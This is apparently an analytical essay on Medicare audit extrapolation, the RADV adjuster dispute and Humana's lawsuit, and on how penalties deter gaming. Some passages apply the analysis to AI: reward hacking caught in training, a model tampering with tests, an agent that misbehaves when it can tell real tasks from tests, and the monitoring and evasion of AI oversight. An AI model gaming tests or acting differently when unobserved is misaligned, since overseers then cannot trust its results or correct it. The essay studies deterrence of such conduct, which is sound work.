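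The ban on review can produce odd results. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2023) described a case in which the error rate fell from about 50 percent to 5 percent, but CMS still extrapolated because the first figure had been high. The lower rate would have reduced the demand, but it might not have justified extrapolating at all.

CMS also requires a qualified statistician to approve the sampling method and review the results. Some contractors need CMS's approval before they notify a provider of an overpayment above $500,000, or above a quarter of the provider's Medicare revenue for the past year. Contractors can demand the point estimate if it is precise and they have sound statistical reasons, though Edwards and colleagues say this is very rare. If the lower limit exceeds the total Medicare paid, the contractor must reduce the demand to that total.

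These rules cover traditional Medicare. A separate 2023 rule allowed extrapolation from RADV audits, but a federal judge vacated it in September 2025 in a case Humana brought (Mintz, *The RADV Odyssey*, 2025).

### How appeals treat objections to the sample

A provider can dispute the findings on individual claims, the sampling method or both. If it wins on a claim, the contractor recalculates the extrapolated total. If it successfully challenges the method, it owes only the overpayments that reviewers found in the sample. The appeal goes first to a Medicare contractor, then to an independent contractor, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court.

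Providers seldom succeed in challenging the method unless they can show that a flaw in it changed the result. Under CMS's manual, a contractor's failure to follow the rules does not by itself invalidate a sample, and a challenger must show an actual error affecting the amount. In the case of the doctor with 15,510 claims, a judge threw out the extrapolation after the doctor's experts objected to two conflicting data files and to overpayments that did not follow a bell curve. The Council reversed the judge after CMS answered that one file was a broader extract, and that anyone could recover the right list from it by removing unpaid claims and claims outside the audit dates.

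Maxmed, a home care agency, lost on similar grounds. According to Midpage's *Maxmed Healthcare Inc v. Thomas*, the agency objected that the contractor had not recorded its random numbers. The Council replied that the manual does not always require contractors to record them if someone can recreate the sample. It also held that CMS may depart from academic statistical norms for practical reasons.

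The best-known ruling on precision is the Fifth Circuit's *Palm Valley Health Care, Incorporated v. Alex M. Azar II* (2020). A contractor read 54 of a Texas home health provider's 10,699 claims and decided that 29 were for patients who didn't qualify for home care. The overpayment on those 29 was $81,681. Applying the sample's average overpayment to all the claims would have given about $16.2 million, but the contractor demanded $12.6 million, the lower limit of its estimate. Palm Valley argued that the sample was too small. The court answered that a larger one would strain limited public funds, and that using the lower limit already favoured the provider.

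The court also reasoned that the true overpayment had a 90 percent chance of being above the demand. That is true only if the method's coverage is 90 percent. Coverage may well have been close to that here, because the 54 percent error rate was below the level at which the plain samples in Edwards and colleagues' three examples began to fail.

Objections based on simulation have been much more effective. One contractor demanded $6 million based on a stratified sample of 55 claims. On appeal, another contractor's statistician simulated the design and found that its coverage was about 85 percent at high error rates. The second contractor rejected the extrapolation, which reduced the demand to less than $220,000. HHS OIG examined ten cases in which providers had avoided $42 million in extrapolated demands, and simulations like this one accounted for $41.5 million of that total.

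Only three of the eight contractors that heard appeals used these tests, so a provider's chances depended partly on which contractor heard its case. The remedy was also out of proportion to the flaw. If a limit was too high 15 percent of the time instead of 10, a more cautious calculation would have fixed it by lowering the demand somewhat. In 2023 CMS added that contractors may not always be able to guarantee 90 percent coverage, and that the standard methods are still generally appropriate. This probably makes it harder for providers to win with this objection, but CMS did not tell contractors how far below 90 percent coverage can acceptably fall.

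Providers also have to object early. *Challenging Medicare Provider Audits*, a lawyer's article in RACmonitor, describes two judges who refused to hear objections to an extrapolation because nobody had raised them at the first two levels of appeal.

### Charging for claims nobody read

Under extrapolation, a provider must repay money on claims that no one has reviewed. The practical case for this is strong. According to Edwards and colleagues, a medical review of a moderate sample takes several months. Palm Valley's claims would have filled 198 samples of the size the contractor used. Without extrapolation, Medicare would have recovered $81,681 of an estimated $16.2 million.

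Maxmed objected that a reviewer must read a patient's file to judge whether that patient needs care. National Law Review reported that the Fifth Circuit rejected this objection in 2017, holding that Congress and CMS had contemplated sampling in such cases. The ruling also makes statistical sense, because auditors can use a sample to estimate how much was overpaid, even though they cannot tell which unread claims are bad. Only the total matters when all the money passes between Medicare and one provider. The same reasoning applies to a model in training, since one model wrote every output, and inverse-probability corrections can scale up the penalty for each hack caught.

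Extrapolation is less suitable when the records belong to different people. Asher, Wang and Morse (2025), in *Realizing the Full Potential of Extrapolation Audits to Address Improper Payments*, suggest auditing whole health care companies at once. A careful clinic could then lose money because of a careless one under the same owner, unless the auditor sampled each clinic separately.

Asher and colleagues also want CMS to demand the point estimate, and to extrapolate whenever it expects to recover more than the audit costs. In the example with 100 claims, demanding the lower limit leaves about $258,000 of the $1.0 million uncollected. But charging the point estimate would overcharge roughly half of all audited providers, compared with about one in ten under the lower limit if it works as intended. Overcharged providers can't recover their losses from those that Medicare undercharged.

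Even a very cautious limit doesn't protect a provider from reviewers' mistakes. Suppose all 10,000 claims are sound, but the reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of them. A typical sample of 100 will then contain five false errors. The point estimate is $250,000, and the provider is charged the one-sided limit of about $109,000 despite owing nothing. A larger sample would make this worse, because the limit would move closer to $250,000.

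The provider has the right to rebut such mistakes. A 1986 CMS ruling, quoted by the Medicare Appeals Council, treats a sample as creating only a presumption about the amount owed, but the provider has to show that the findings or the statistics are wrong. Each of Palm Valley's sampled claims stood for about 198 others, so reversing one finding of average size would take roughly $560,000 off the point estimate. Palm Valley's appeals reduced the number of bad claims from 29 to 25.

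Appealing is slow and expensive. The Fifth Circuit put the average appeal at about five years, although the statutory deadlines add up to roughly one. Medicare cannot start collecting until the second level of appeal is over, but it can then withhold money from new claims while the provider is still contesting the old ones. The law firm AGG warns in *OIG Weighs-In on the Review of Extrapolated Overpayments* that this can threaten a provider's survival. Providers in hardship can ask to repay over six months to three years, or up to five in extreme cases, with interest.

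Repayment can also cost a provider more than it gained. Palm Valley had provided services to the patients, and Medicare took back the whole fee because the patients weren't eligible. Providers have a legal defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that Medicare shouldn't have paid, but Palm Valley did not raise it. If the defence succeeds for a sampled claim, the contractor counts that claim's overpayment as zero, which also lowers the charge for the unread claims.

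## The dispute over extrapolation in Medicare Advantage

Providers in traditional Medicare usually lose when they object to extrapolation, but insurers in Medicare Advantage have done much better. CMS first proposed in 2010 to charge them for estimated errors in records it had not reviewed, and it appears never to have collected an extrapolated amount from a RADV audit.

### From sampled members to whole contracts

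In the early RADV audits, CMS took back money only for the members whose records its coders had read. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026), CMS audited few plans and recovered small sums. It then paused the audits for several years and in 2010 proposed extrapolating from each sample to the whole contract, an agreement between CMS and an insurer that can cover many thousands of members.

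CMS set out a revised method in February 2012:

1. Rank the contract's eligible members by risk score and divide them into three equal groups.
2. Draw up to 67 members at random from each group, for a total of up to 201.
3. Check their diagnoses against medical records, recalculate what Medicare should have paid for each member, and weight the errors to represent the whole contract.
4. Take the lower end of a 99 percent confidence interval.
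5. Subtract a *fee-for-service adjuster*, an allowance for diagnosis errors in the traditional Medicare data behind the payment rates. "Fee-for-service" is another name for traditional Medicare.

Suppose a contract has 30,000 eligible members, with 10,000 in each of the three risk groups. The average overpayment per sampled member is $100 in the low-risk group, $300 in the middle group and $800 in the high-risk group, with standard deviations of $600, $1,200 and $2,500. Charging only for the sampled members would recover $80,400, while the point estimate for the whole contract is $12 million. The lower end of the 99 percent interval, which the 2012 method used, is about $3.1 million. The 90 percent limit that CMS recommends in traditional Medicare would be about $7.6 million, so the 2012 method was generous to insurers even before any adjuster.

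CMS did not say how large the adjuster would be and instead promised a study. It used the 2012 method to audit payments for 2011, 2012 and 2013, but *CMS Announces and Solicits Comments on Expanded RADV Audit Methodology*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the 2018 proposal, notes that CMS had not used the method to seek contract-level recoveries. In the *Amicus Curiae Brief Economists and Health Policy Scholars* (2026), academics supporting the government argue that adopting the adjuster delayed recoveries and that CMS never applied it in an audit it issued.

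### How the adjuster would work

Insurers argued that nobody audits the traditional Medicare diagnoses used to set payment rates the way RADV audits insurers' diagnoses. If some of those traditional Medicare diagnoses are unsupported, the payment for each diagnosis may be too low.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients in traditional Medicare have a condition that adds $3,000 to each patient's costs. Doctors record the condition for all 20 and also for five patients who don't have it. The 25 recorded patients cost an extra $60,000 in total, so the formula prices a diagnosis at $2,400 instead of $3,000.

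Now suppose an insurer has 100 identical patients and makes the same five mistakes. Medicare pays it 25 × $2,400, or $60,000, which is the right total. If an audit removes the five unsupported diagnoses, the insurer must repay $12,000 and keeps $48,000 for patients whose condition costs $60,000.

An exact adjuster would let the insurer keep one unsupported diagnosis for every four supported ones, the same proportion as in traditional Medicare.

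| Insurer's diagnoses per 100 patients | Paid before the audit | Left after full recovery | Left with the adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 supported, 5 unsupported | $60,000 | $48,000 | $60,000 |
| 20 supported, 10 unsupported | $72,000 | $48,000 | $60,000 |
| 20 supported, 0 unsupported | $48,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |

The insurer in the last row made no mistakes and is still $12,000 short. The adjuster makes no difference to this insurer because there is no recovery to reduce. If the price of a diagnosis is too low, the better remedy is to correct it for every insurer by auditing a sample of traditional Medicare's records and basing the price on supported diagnoses. In this example, the price would rise to $3,000, and a full audit would leave each of the three insurers with $60,000.

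The insurers' argument also depends on traditional Medicare's doctors recording nearly all the real cases. Suppose they record only 15 of the 20 and still add five false ones. As in the earlier example of incomplete records, the formula then pays an amount for every patient, here $187.50, plus $2,062.50 for each diagnosis. An insurer that records all 20 real cases and five false ones receives about $70,300. A full audit removes the false ones and leaves exactly $60,000, so applying an adjuster would overpay the insurer.

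Both cases follow from a property of the formula. For groups of patients with the same illnesses and costs:

payment = actual cost + price per diagnosis × (insurer's diagnoses − traditional Medicare's diagnoses)

After a full audit, the insurer has only supported diagnoses left. It is underpaid if it has fewer of these than all the diagnoses, supported or not, that doctors in traditional Medicare would have recorded for the same patients. The insurer is therefore underpaid in the first example, where it has 20 diagnoses and those doctors would have recorded 25, but not in the second, where both numbers are 20.

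Rough figures suggest that an audit could leave average payments close to what similar patients would bring under traditional Medicare's coding. MedPAC projected that coding would leave payments in 2026 about 4 percent too high after the cut required by law. The U.S. Department of Justice cites a CMS estimate that 7 percent of payments to insurers are overpayments. If an audit removed that 7 percent from every insurer, average payments would be about 3 percent below the traditional level (1.04 × 0.93 = 0.97). But the two figures come from different methods, and the 7 percent estimate may predate the V28 formula. Insurers also differ widely from the average, and one that codes 20 percent above traditional Medicare could lose all its unsupported diagnoses and still be overpaid.

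### The study and the objections to it

In its 2018 proposal, CMS used the promised study to justify dropping the adjuster. CMS had concluded from the study that errors in traditional Medicare's claims had no "systematic effect" on risk scores, and therefore none on payments to insurers. Commenters criticized the study at length, and some submitted their own. CMS extended the comment period several times and released the underlying data. It also repeated the study because it had not kept all the data from the original.

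CMS's conclusion, as worded, doesn't fully address the insurers' objection. In the first row of the table, errors in traditional Medicare have no effect on the insurer's total payment before the audit. The shortfall appears only when the auditor removes errors from the insurer's data but leaves them in the traditional Medicare data used to set the price.

Under ASOP No. 45, the American actuarial profession's standard on risk adjustment, actuaries should use input data reasonably consistent with the data used to develop the model. A formula built on unaudited diagnoses and applied to audited ones may not meet that test. America's Health Insurance Plans' *Amicus Brief* (2026), supporting Humana, argues that CMS's later reasons for leaving out the adjuster "defy sound actuarial practice". Insurers have an obvious interest in this argument, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. Their case is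 weak on how many unsupported diagnoses traditional Medicare contains and whether missed diagnoses cancel them out.

That is hard to measure because an insurer in a RADV audit needs only one good record to support a diagnosis. Suppose 30 percent of individual notes fail to support the diagnosis billed with them, and a patient has three visits for the condition. If the failures are independent, all three notes fail only 2.7 percent of the time. If the doctor copies the same inadequate sentence into each note, all three fail 30 percent of the time. A reviewer who reads one note per patient would find a 30 percent failure rate in both cases, and an adjuster based on that figure could be more than ten times too large.

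To set a fair adjuster, CMS would have to review traditional Medicare's records the same way it reviews insurers' records, allowing the same choice of notes and applying the same rules for coders. That would be awkward to arrange because traditional Medicare has no insurer responsible for finding the best record of each patient's condition, and doctors have little reason to search for it.

### The 2023 rule

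CMS issued its final rule in February 2023, more than four years after proposing it. The 2018 proposal had considered extrapolating back to 2011, but *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023) limited extrapolation to payments for 2018 and later, for both CMS's own audits and the inspector general's. For 2011 to 2017, CMS would collect only the overpayments found in the samples. CMS did not commit to the 2012 sampling design and reserved the right to use any statistically valid method.

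The concession on earlier years would reduce one year's charge for the contract with 30,000 members from $3.1 million to $80,400. It also weakened deterrence, since insurers could see that delaying a final rule had cancelled most of what they might have owed.

CMS left out the adjuster and no longer relied on its study. It argued that an unsupported diagnosis never met the conditions for payment, so the insurer must return the whole amount regardless of any error in the price. The Medicare statute requires CMS to adjust payments to ensure *actuarial equivalence*, which roughly means paying an insurer what traditional Medicare would expect to spend on the same people. CMS said this requirement governs how it sets payments and does not limit what it can recover in an audit.

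CMS also objected that an adjuster would correct payments only for the insurers it happened to audit. This is a strong objection to the remedy, but it doesn't show that the price is right, and an audited insurer would still be left $12,000 short.

CMS also pointed to the legally required cut in private plans' risk scores. It considered it unreasonable to read the statute as requiring that cut while forbidding CMS to enforce its documentation rules without an offset. The cut suggests that Congress thought diagnosis coding made payments too high. But because the cut is uniform, it doesn't show whether an audit leaves a particular insurer underpaid.

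The legal argument drew on a case that UnitedHealthcare had lost in 2021. Medicare requires insurers to repay the money they received for a diagnosis within 60 days of learning that it lacks support. UnitedHealthcare said this rule also needed an adjuster. The federal appeals court in Washington held that actuarial equivalence did not apply to the duty to repay. It found no evidence that traditional Medicare's data were systematically skewed, and thought it "implausible" that unsupported codes there were depressing payments to insurers.

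That case did not involve RADV. An insurer that repays only the errors it knows about may keep many others, whereas an extrapolated audit aims to recover an estimate of all of them, so any mismatch with traditional Medicare has a larger effect in an audit. Using the lower confidence limit offsets some of this effect, but the offset shrinks as the sample grows. If CMS read 2,000 members' records instead of 201, the offset would shrink by about two-thirds, while the error in the price would stay the same.

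### Humana's lawsuit

Humana sued in September 2023. It argued that CMS had dropped the adjuster without adequate reasons, had no authority to apply the rule to past years, and had not followed rulemaking procedure. According to Becker's *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule*, Humana may have had more at stake than any other major insurer, with as much as $900 million, or 17 percent of its 2023 earnings, subject to recovery.

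On September 25, 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court for northern Texas vacated the rule on the procedural claim in *Humana Inc. v. Becerra*. Under the Medicare statute, a provision of a final rule can't take effect unless it is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal or the public has another chance to comment. In 2018 CMS had justified dropping the adjuster by citing its study and the unfairness of correcting payments only to audited plans. By 2023 it was arguing that actuarial equivalence did not apply to audits. The judge called this a "surprise switch" and held that insurers could not have anticipated it. CMS had asked in 2019 how actuarial equivalence should bear on its proposal, but he found the request too vague to warn them.

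The judge did not decide whether CMS needs an adjuster, whether its study was sound, or whether extrapolation is a fair way to estimate what an insurer owes. According to National Law Review, he seemed sympathetic to Humana's complaint about past years but did not rule on it or on the claim that CMS had acted arbitrarily.

The government appealed in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice points out that CMS proposed to leave out the adjuster and then did so. It argues that the "logical outgrowth" test applies to what a rule provides, not to the agency's reasons for it, and that agencies should be free to improve their reasoning after reading comments. This reading of the statute is plausible, but insurers had spent years criticizing a study that CMS set aside in the final rule, so they had some reason to feel they had answered the wrong argument.

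The clerk's notice in *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) scheduled oral argument before the Fifth Circuit for October 5, 2026. The case was renamed after the health secretary changed. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. A government win would presumably revive the rule but leave open the two claims that Judge O'Connor did not decide.

### Auditing every contract

In May 2025, before the Texas ruling, CMS announced that it would audit all eligible contracts, about 550 a year instead of about 60, and increase its medical coders from 40 to about 2,000. It wanted to clear the backlog for 2018 to 2024 quickly. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*, from an association of nursing homes and assisted living providers, cites federal estimates of about $17 billion a year in overpayments for unsupported diagnoses.

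The ruling cost CMS a rule that let it charge insurers for more than the sampled errors, but the audits continued. Conventus Law's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* describes a January 2026 memo in which CMS made some operational concessions to insurers but largely kept to its plan.

The sampling has changed as well. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* reports that CMS will draw 35, 50, 100 or 200 members per contract for payment year 2020, depending on how many are eligible. CMS uses two predictive models to find members whose risk scores are likely to fall most in an audit. Members are eligible if they rank in the top quarter nationally on at least one model, compared with the top tenth for 2018 and 2019. CMS has not decided whether to extrapolate from these audits.

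This design should find more errors per chart than the 2012 method, which took a third of its sample from the members with the lowest risk scores. But if CMS extrapolates, the estimate can cover only the eligible members, not the whole contract.

Targeting also changes what a fair adjuster would be. If a model picked out patients because their diagnoses looked doubtful, honest mistakes would be unusually common among them. An adjuster based on ordinary traditional Medicare patients would therefore be too small, and the right comparison is with traditional Medicare patients who would score just as high on the same models.

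The inspector general has continued to audit individual contracts. Its September 2026 reports covered two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, with almost $180 million in overpayments between them, according to Parduhn. The 2023 rule would have allowed CMS to collect extrapolated findings from the inspector general's audits too, so the outcome of Humana's case could also affect how much insurers repay after such audits.

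### The November 2026 proposal

On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed changes to RADV as part of a larger rule against fraud and improper payment. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that CMS expects the audit changes to bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year and will accept comments until January 19, 2027. The larger rule would also require Medicare Advantage plans to report providers they suspect of fraud, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026). CMS expects the whole rule to save $90 billion over ten years.

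The estimate for the audits is far higher than the previous one. Healthcare Dive reported that the government initially estimated $4.7 billion over ten years for the 2023 rule, or less than half a billion a year. The increase is probably due in part to auditing all contracts instead of a few dozen.

CMS could not recover $9 billion from sampled members alone. Two hundred members from each of 550 contracts make 110,000 people, so it would have to find an average of about $82,000 in overpayments per person, more than four times what Medicare pays for an average member. CMS must therefore be counting on extrapolation or on reviewing far more records than it does now.

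Investors seem to have taken the proposal seriously. EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026) reports that two days after the proposal, Humana's shares fell 13 percent, UnitedHealth's 10 percent and those of CVS, which owns Aetna, 5 percent. The article relies on a promotional commentary, and other news may have contributed to the declines. Still, the declines suggest that the prospect of paying for records auditors have not read worries insurers in a way that the old audits did not.

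With a new rule, CMS can include its legal argument about actuarial equivalence in the proposal, where insurers can respond to it. That would address the defect Judge O'Connor found and bring the question he avoided, whether full recovery underpays insurers, closer to a decision.

### How the insurance marketplaces set a baseline

Another federal audit programme has a built-in baseline. Under the Affordable Care Act, people can buy private insurance through public marketplaces. Within each state, insurers with healthier members pay insurers with sicker ones, and the health department checks the diagnoses behind these transfers through a version of RADV called HHS-RADV.

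Each insurer hires an independent auditor to review a sample of its members, usually 200, and the department checks some of that work. The department sorts conditions into three groups by how often audits fail to confirm them, and compares each insurer's failure rate in a group with the national average. It adjusts risk scores only for outliers.

Suppose the national average failure rate for one group of conditions is 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An insurer at 13 percent is close enough to the average that the department leaves its scores alone. An insurer at 24 percent is 3.5 standard deviations above the average, so the department reduces the part of its risk scores that comes from those conditions by 14 percent, the difference between 24 and 10. Since the 2019 benefit year, the adjustment has started at about 1.6 standard deviations from the average and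 increased to the full difference at 3. The department can also raise the scores of an insurer with unusually few failures.

This method avoids the problem in the adjuster dispute because every insurer faces the same review, and the department charges nobody for an ordinary level of error. However, an insurer can add unsupported diagnoses without penalty until it becomes an outlier, and if all insurers do so, the average rises and none stands out.

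Comparing insurers only with each other does limited damage in the marketplaces, because the money moves between insurers. If every insurer in a state inflates its scores by 10 percent, the transfers stay roughly the same. In Medicare Advantage, the government would pay for the inflation, and the comparison would excuse whatever all the insurers do. The baseline has to come from people who don't gain by adding diagnoses, so traditional Medicare is the natural choice despite the poor quality of its records.

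An extrapolated penalty needs a baseline measured by the same standard as the sample. A small mismatch between the two costs the audited party little if the auditor charges only for the errors it finds in 100 charts, but a hundred times as much if each error is taken to represent a hundred.

The same mistake is easy to make with a coding model. Suppose a developer requires the model to match human programmers, whose solutions pass a weak check 90 percent of the time. The developer runs a strong check on a sample of the model's solutions, and 78 percent pass. The model appears to fall 12 points short of the humans. But if only 80 percent of the human solutions would pass the strong check, the real shortfall is two points, and a penalty extrapolated from the 12-point gap would be six times as large as it should be.

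## Setting a penalty large enough to deter

Even if the courts let CMS extrapolate, an insurer that inflates its diagnoses could still come out ahead. Repayment takes back at most what the insurer gained, and only in the years when an auditor comes. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as a gamble of this sort. In the essay, which first appeared in 1968, people offend when the gamble is worth more to them than anything else they could do with their time and money:

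value of offending = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here *p* is the chance of conviction, *Y* is the gain, *f* is the penalty in money and *U* measures how much the person values a given sum. Someone who is *risk neutral* values a gamble at its average payoff, so the formula reduces to Y − pf. Offending then stops paying when:

p × f > Y

The penalty *f* includes any repayment. If an insurer gains $2,000 from a false diagnosis and has a one-in-ten chance of being penalized for it, *f* must exceed $20,000 to deter the insurer.

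### Which party, and which records

In a Medicare audit, CMS or its contractor picks a party to audit, then picks which of that party's records to read. Extrapolation makes up for reading only some of the records, but not for the parties that nobody audited.

Take the provider from the earlier example that owes $1.0 million on 10,000 claims. A contractor that reads 100 claims and uses the lower end of the two-sided interval will typically demand 67 percent of that. If contractors audit one such provider in ten, the expected repayment is 0.1 × 0.67, or 6.7 percent of the gain. To make overbilling a losing bet, the contractor would have to multiply its demand by about 15:

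multiplier = 1 ÷ (chance of an audit × share of the gain recovered)

| Providers audited | What an audited provider repays | Expected repayment, as a share of the gain | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Errors in the 100 sampled claims | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | Lower limit | 6.7% | 15 |
| 1 in 10 | Point estimate | 10% | 10 |
| All | Lower limit | 67% | 1.5 |
| All | Point estimate | 100% | 1 |

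In 1998, the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell recommended the same kind of multiplier for lawsuits. They argued that a court should set total damages at the harm divided by the chance that the person who caused it is held liable.

CMS now plans to audit about 550 Medicare Advantage contracts a year instead of about 60, and the lower rows of the table help explain why this matters. If CMS also recovered 67 percent of each overpayment, the increase in audits would cut the multiplier it needs from about 14 to 1.5. Without extrapolation, it would need a much larger multiplier even if it audited every contract. In the earlier example of a contract with 30,000 members, charging only for the sampled members recovered $80,400 of $12 million, so the multiplier would have to be about 150.

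A multiplier of 15 would also fail to deter a provider that makes few false claims, because the lower limit is usually zero or less when errors are rare. A provider that keeps its false claims to 2 percent would repay, on average, about 9 percent of its gain when audited. Deterring it would take a multiplier of about 110. Delay also weakens the penalty. In 2025 CMS still had audits of 2018 payments to finish. If an insurer can earn 8 percent a year on its money and pays seven years late without interest, the multiplier needed to deter it rises from 15 to about 26.

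Extrapolated repayment and a multiplier also need different justifications, because repayment recovers an estimate of what the provider owes, while a multiplier punishes the provider by charging it for the chance that it would have escaped detection. The False Claims Act allows the government to collect three times its losses plus a fine for each false claim, but not when the provider made an honest mistake. Even if every audit led to repayment of three times the lower limit, the expected cost at a one-in-ten audit rate would be only 20 percent of the gain, before fines.

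### Auditing rarely and punishing hard

If only the product of *p* and *f* matters, the cheapest way to deter is to catch very few offenders and punish them severely. Becker derived this from the total loss that crime causes society:

loss = D + C + b × p × f × O

*D* is the harm from offences minus the offenders' gains, *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people, *O* is the number of offences, and *b* is what society loses for each dollar of punishment. For fines, *b* is about zero because someone receives the money. For prison, it is above one. Halving the probability of conviction, *p*, and doubling the punishment, *f*, leaves the number of risk-neutral offenders unchanged, so *D* and the total loss from punishment, *bpfO*, stay the same while *C* falls. A government could keep doing this until *p* is almost zero.

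Suppose an audit costs $200,000 and there are 500 insurers. Auditing all of them costs $100 million a year. Auditing five, with penalties a hundred times as large, costs $1 million and gives each insurer the same expected penalty. If insurers dislike risk, the second scheme deters them more.

Becker did not expect real offenders to behave that way. Studies of seven major felonies, using data from US states, had found that crime usually responded more to a change in the chance of conviction (*p*) than to an equal percentage change in punishment (*f*). In the theory, this means that offenders like risk, and society then does best with moderate values of both *p* and *f*. Crime could also respond this way if offenders ignore distant penalties, and the field studies of audits provide some evidence on which explanation is better.

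Even for risk-neutral offenders, the advice stops working once the penalty exceeds what the audited party can pay. If a provider gained $1.0 million and can pay only $3.0 million before it goes bankrupt, the chance of catching it has to be more than one in three to deter it, however large the official penalty is.

An AI agent may have nothing to lose from a penalty. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* is motivated by the worry that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems, which would make a later penalty useless. The paper proposes hiding from the agent whether a task is real or a test. In a simple version, an agent gains *G* by misbehaving on a real task but loses its chance of deployment, worth *V*, if it misbehaves on a test. If the agent puts the chance of a test at *t*, it expects to lose more than it gains by misbehaving when t × V > (1 − t) × G. This is close to Becker's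 condition, with deployment at stake instead of money. The deterrent fails if the agent can tell tests from real tasks, just as an audit fails if the audited party can predict the sample.

Heavy penalties also change how honest parties behave. Suppose the expected penalty for a diagnosis that would fail review, allowing for the chance of an audit, is *k* times what the diagnosis pays. If a risk-neutral insurer thinks a diagnosis has a chance *q* of failing, it will report the diagnosis only when:

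q < 1 ÷ k

With *k* barely above 1, reporting is profitable for almost any diagnosis that might pass. With *k* at 2, the insurer reports only diagnoses that are more likely than not to pass. With *k* at 10, it drops a diagnosis with a 15 percent chance of failing, even though that diagnosis is probably correct. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of sound records, a *k* above 20 makes every report unprofitable. A penalty just large enough to deter outright fabrication is therefore only a minimum. A higher penalty also deters guesses, but it leads the insurer to leave out some true diagnoses.

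Honest parties bear more risk as well. With a one-in-ten audit rate and a multiplier of ten, an insurer whose honest mistakes bring in $1.0 million a year would pay nothing in most years and about $10 million when audited. That is fair on average, but a small insurer might not survive an audit year. Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1979 that when people dislike risk, the best fine can be well below the maximum, because bearing risk makes them worse off.

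Offenders can also spend money to avoid getting caught. The economist Arun Malik showed in 1990 that this, too, can make the best fine lower than the maximum, because larger fines give offenders more reason to conceal what they did. Suppose a provider can pay a consultant $50,000 to disguise its false claims, which cuts the chance of detection from 10 to 5 percent. At a penalty of $1.0 million, hiring the consultant saves the provider nothing. If the penalty doubles to $2.0 million, the provider hires the consultant, and the expected cost of offending rises from $100,000 to $150,000 instead of $200,000. Reviewers also find half as many false claims, so the audit is less accurate in measuring how common they are. If the consultant could prevent detection entirely for $50,000, the expected cost of offending would never exceed that fee, however large the penalty.

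AI can make evasion cheaper. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a regulator that uses AI to detect violations. They find that the threshold for deterring a firm is higher when the firm can also use AI to reduce its redesign costs. They also find that partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence, especially when people have to review what the AI flags.

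Suppose 200 of 10,000 records contain violations and staff can review 300 flags. One detector flags 60 percent of the violations and 2 percent of the sound records, 316 flags in all. Staff review 300 of these at random and confirm about 114 violations. A more sensitive detector flags 90 percent of the violations but also 8 percent of the sound records, 964 flags in all. Staff again review 300 at random but confirm only about 56 violations. The chance of catching a given violation falls from 57 to 28 percent, so the penalty would have to double to deter as well as before.

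Very heavy penalties can also remove any reason to stop at a small offence. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence *marginal deterrence*. An extrapolated charge preserves it at first, because more false claims mean a larger demand. But suppose the provider owns only $5.0 million and the multiplier is 15. Once reviewers find 12 bad claims in 100, the demand is nearly $5.0 million, and further false claims add almost nothing to what the provider can lose. Similarly, if every kind of tampering earns the same low reward in training, a model that has changed one test loses nothing more by rewriting the whole file.

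Raising a penalty can lower the chance that it is imposed. Becker noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh. For the same reason, reviewers might hesitate to reject a claim. In the Palm Valley case, one rejected claim of average size added about $560,000 to the point estimate. With a multiplier of 15, it would have added $8.4 million.

### When the auditor can choose

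The calculations above treat the audit rate as fixed. But an auditor with a limited budget may decide how often to audit based on how much gaming it expects to find. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. Suppose an insurer gains $1 million by inflating its diagnoses and pays $10 million if caught. The auditor spends $0.2 million on each audit and values catching an offender at $2 million.

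| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer complies | Insurer 0, auditor −$0.2 million | Both 0 |
| Insurer inflates | Insurer −$9 million, auditor +$1.8 million | Insurer +$1 million, auditor 0 |

If the insurer always complies, audits waste money and the auditor stops. Inflating then pays, so the insurer starts. That makes audits worthwhile again, and once they resume, the insurer goes back to complying. The game therefore has no *pure equilibrium*, in which each side always does the same thing and neither wants to change. It has only a *mixed* one, in which each side acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options:

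audit rate = gain ÷ penalty = 1 ÷ 10 = 10 percent

inflation rate = cost of an audit ÷ value of a catch = 0.2 ÷ 2 = 10 percent

Doubling the penalty to $20 million halves the audit rate to 5 percent, but the insurer still inflates 10 percent of the time. The political scientist George Tsebelis used this reasoning around 1990 to argue that heavier penalties do not reduce crime.

The paradox depends on two assumptions. One is that the value of a catch to the auditor does not grow with the penalty. If the auditor keeps the penalty, a catch is worth $10 million and the insurer inflates only 2 percent of the time. Doubling the penalty then cuts the rate to 1 percent. But paying auditors out of penalties gives them a reason to report violations that didn't happen.

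The other assumption is that the auditor can't commit to an audit rate. If a law required the auditor to check 11 percent of insurers every year, a $10 million penalty would make inflating unprofitable, and a larger penalty would let the auditor do fewer audits without more gaming. But the auditor would have to keep paying for audits that found nothing, and someone would eventually propose cutting them.

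The same problem arises when people oversee reliable AI. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that organizations may have to pay human overseers more to motivate them as AI systems become more reliable. If checking an output takes $10 of effort and one output in 100 is wrong, a reviewer paid only for catches needs more than $1,000 per catch. At one error in 10,000, the figure is $100,000. Planting known errors in 2 percent of the outputs would lower it to about $500, although reviewers might learn to recognize the planted errors.

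### Training a solver and an auditor together

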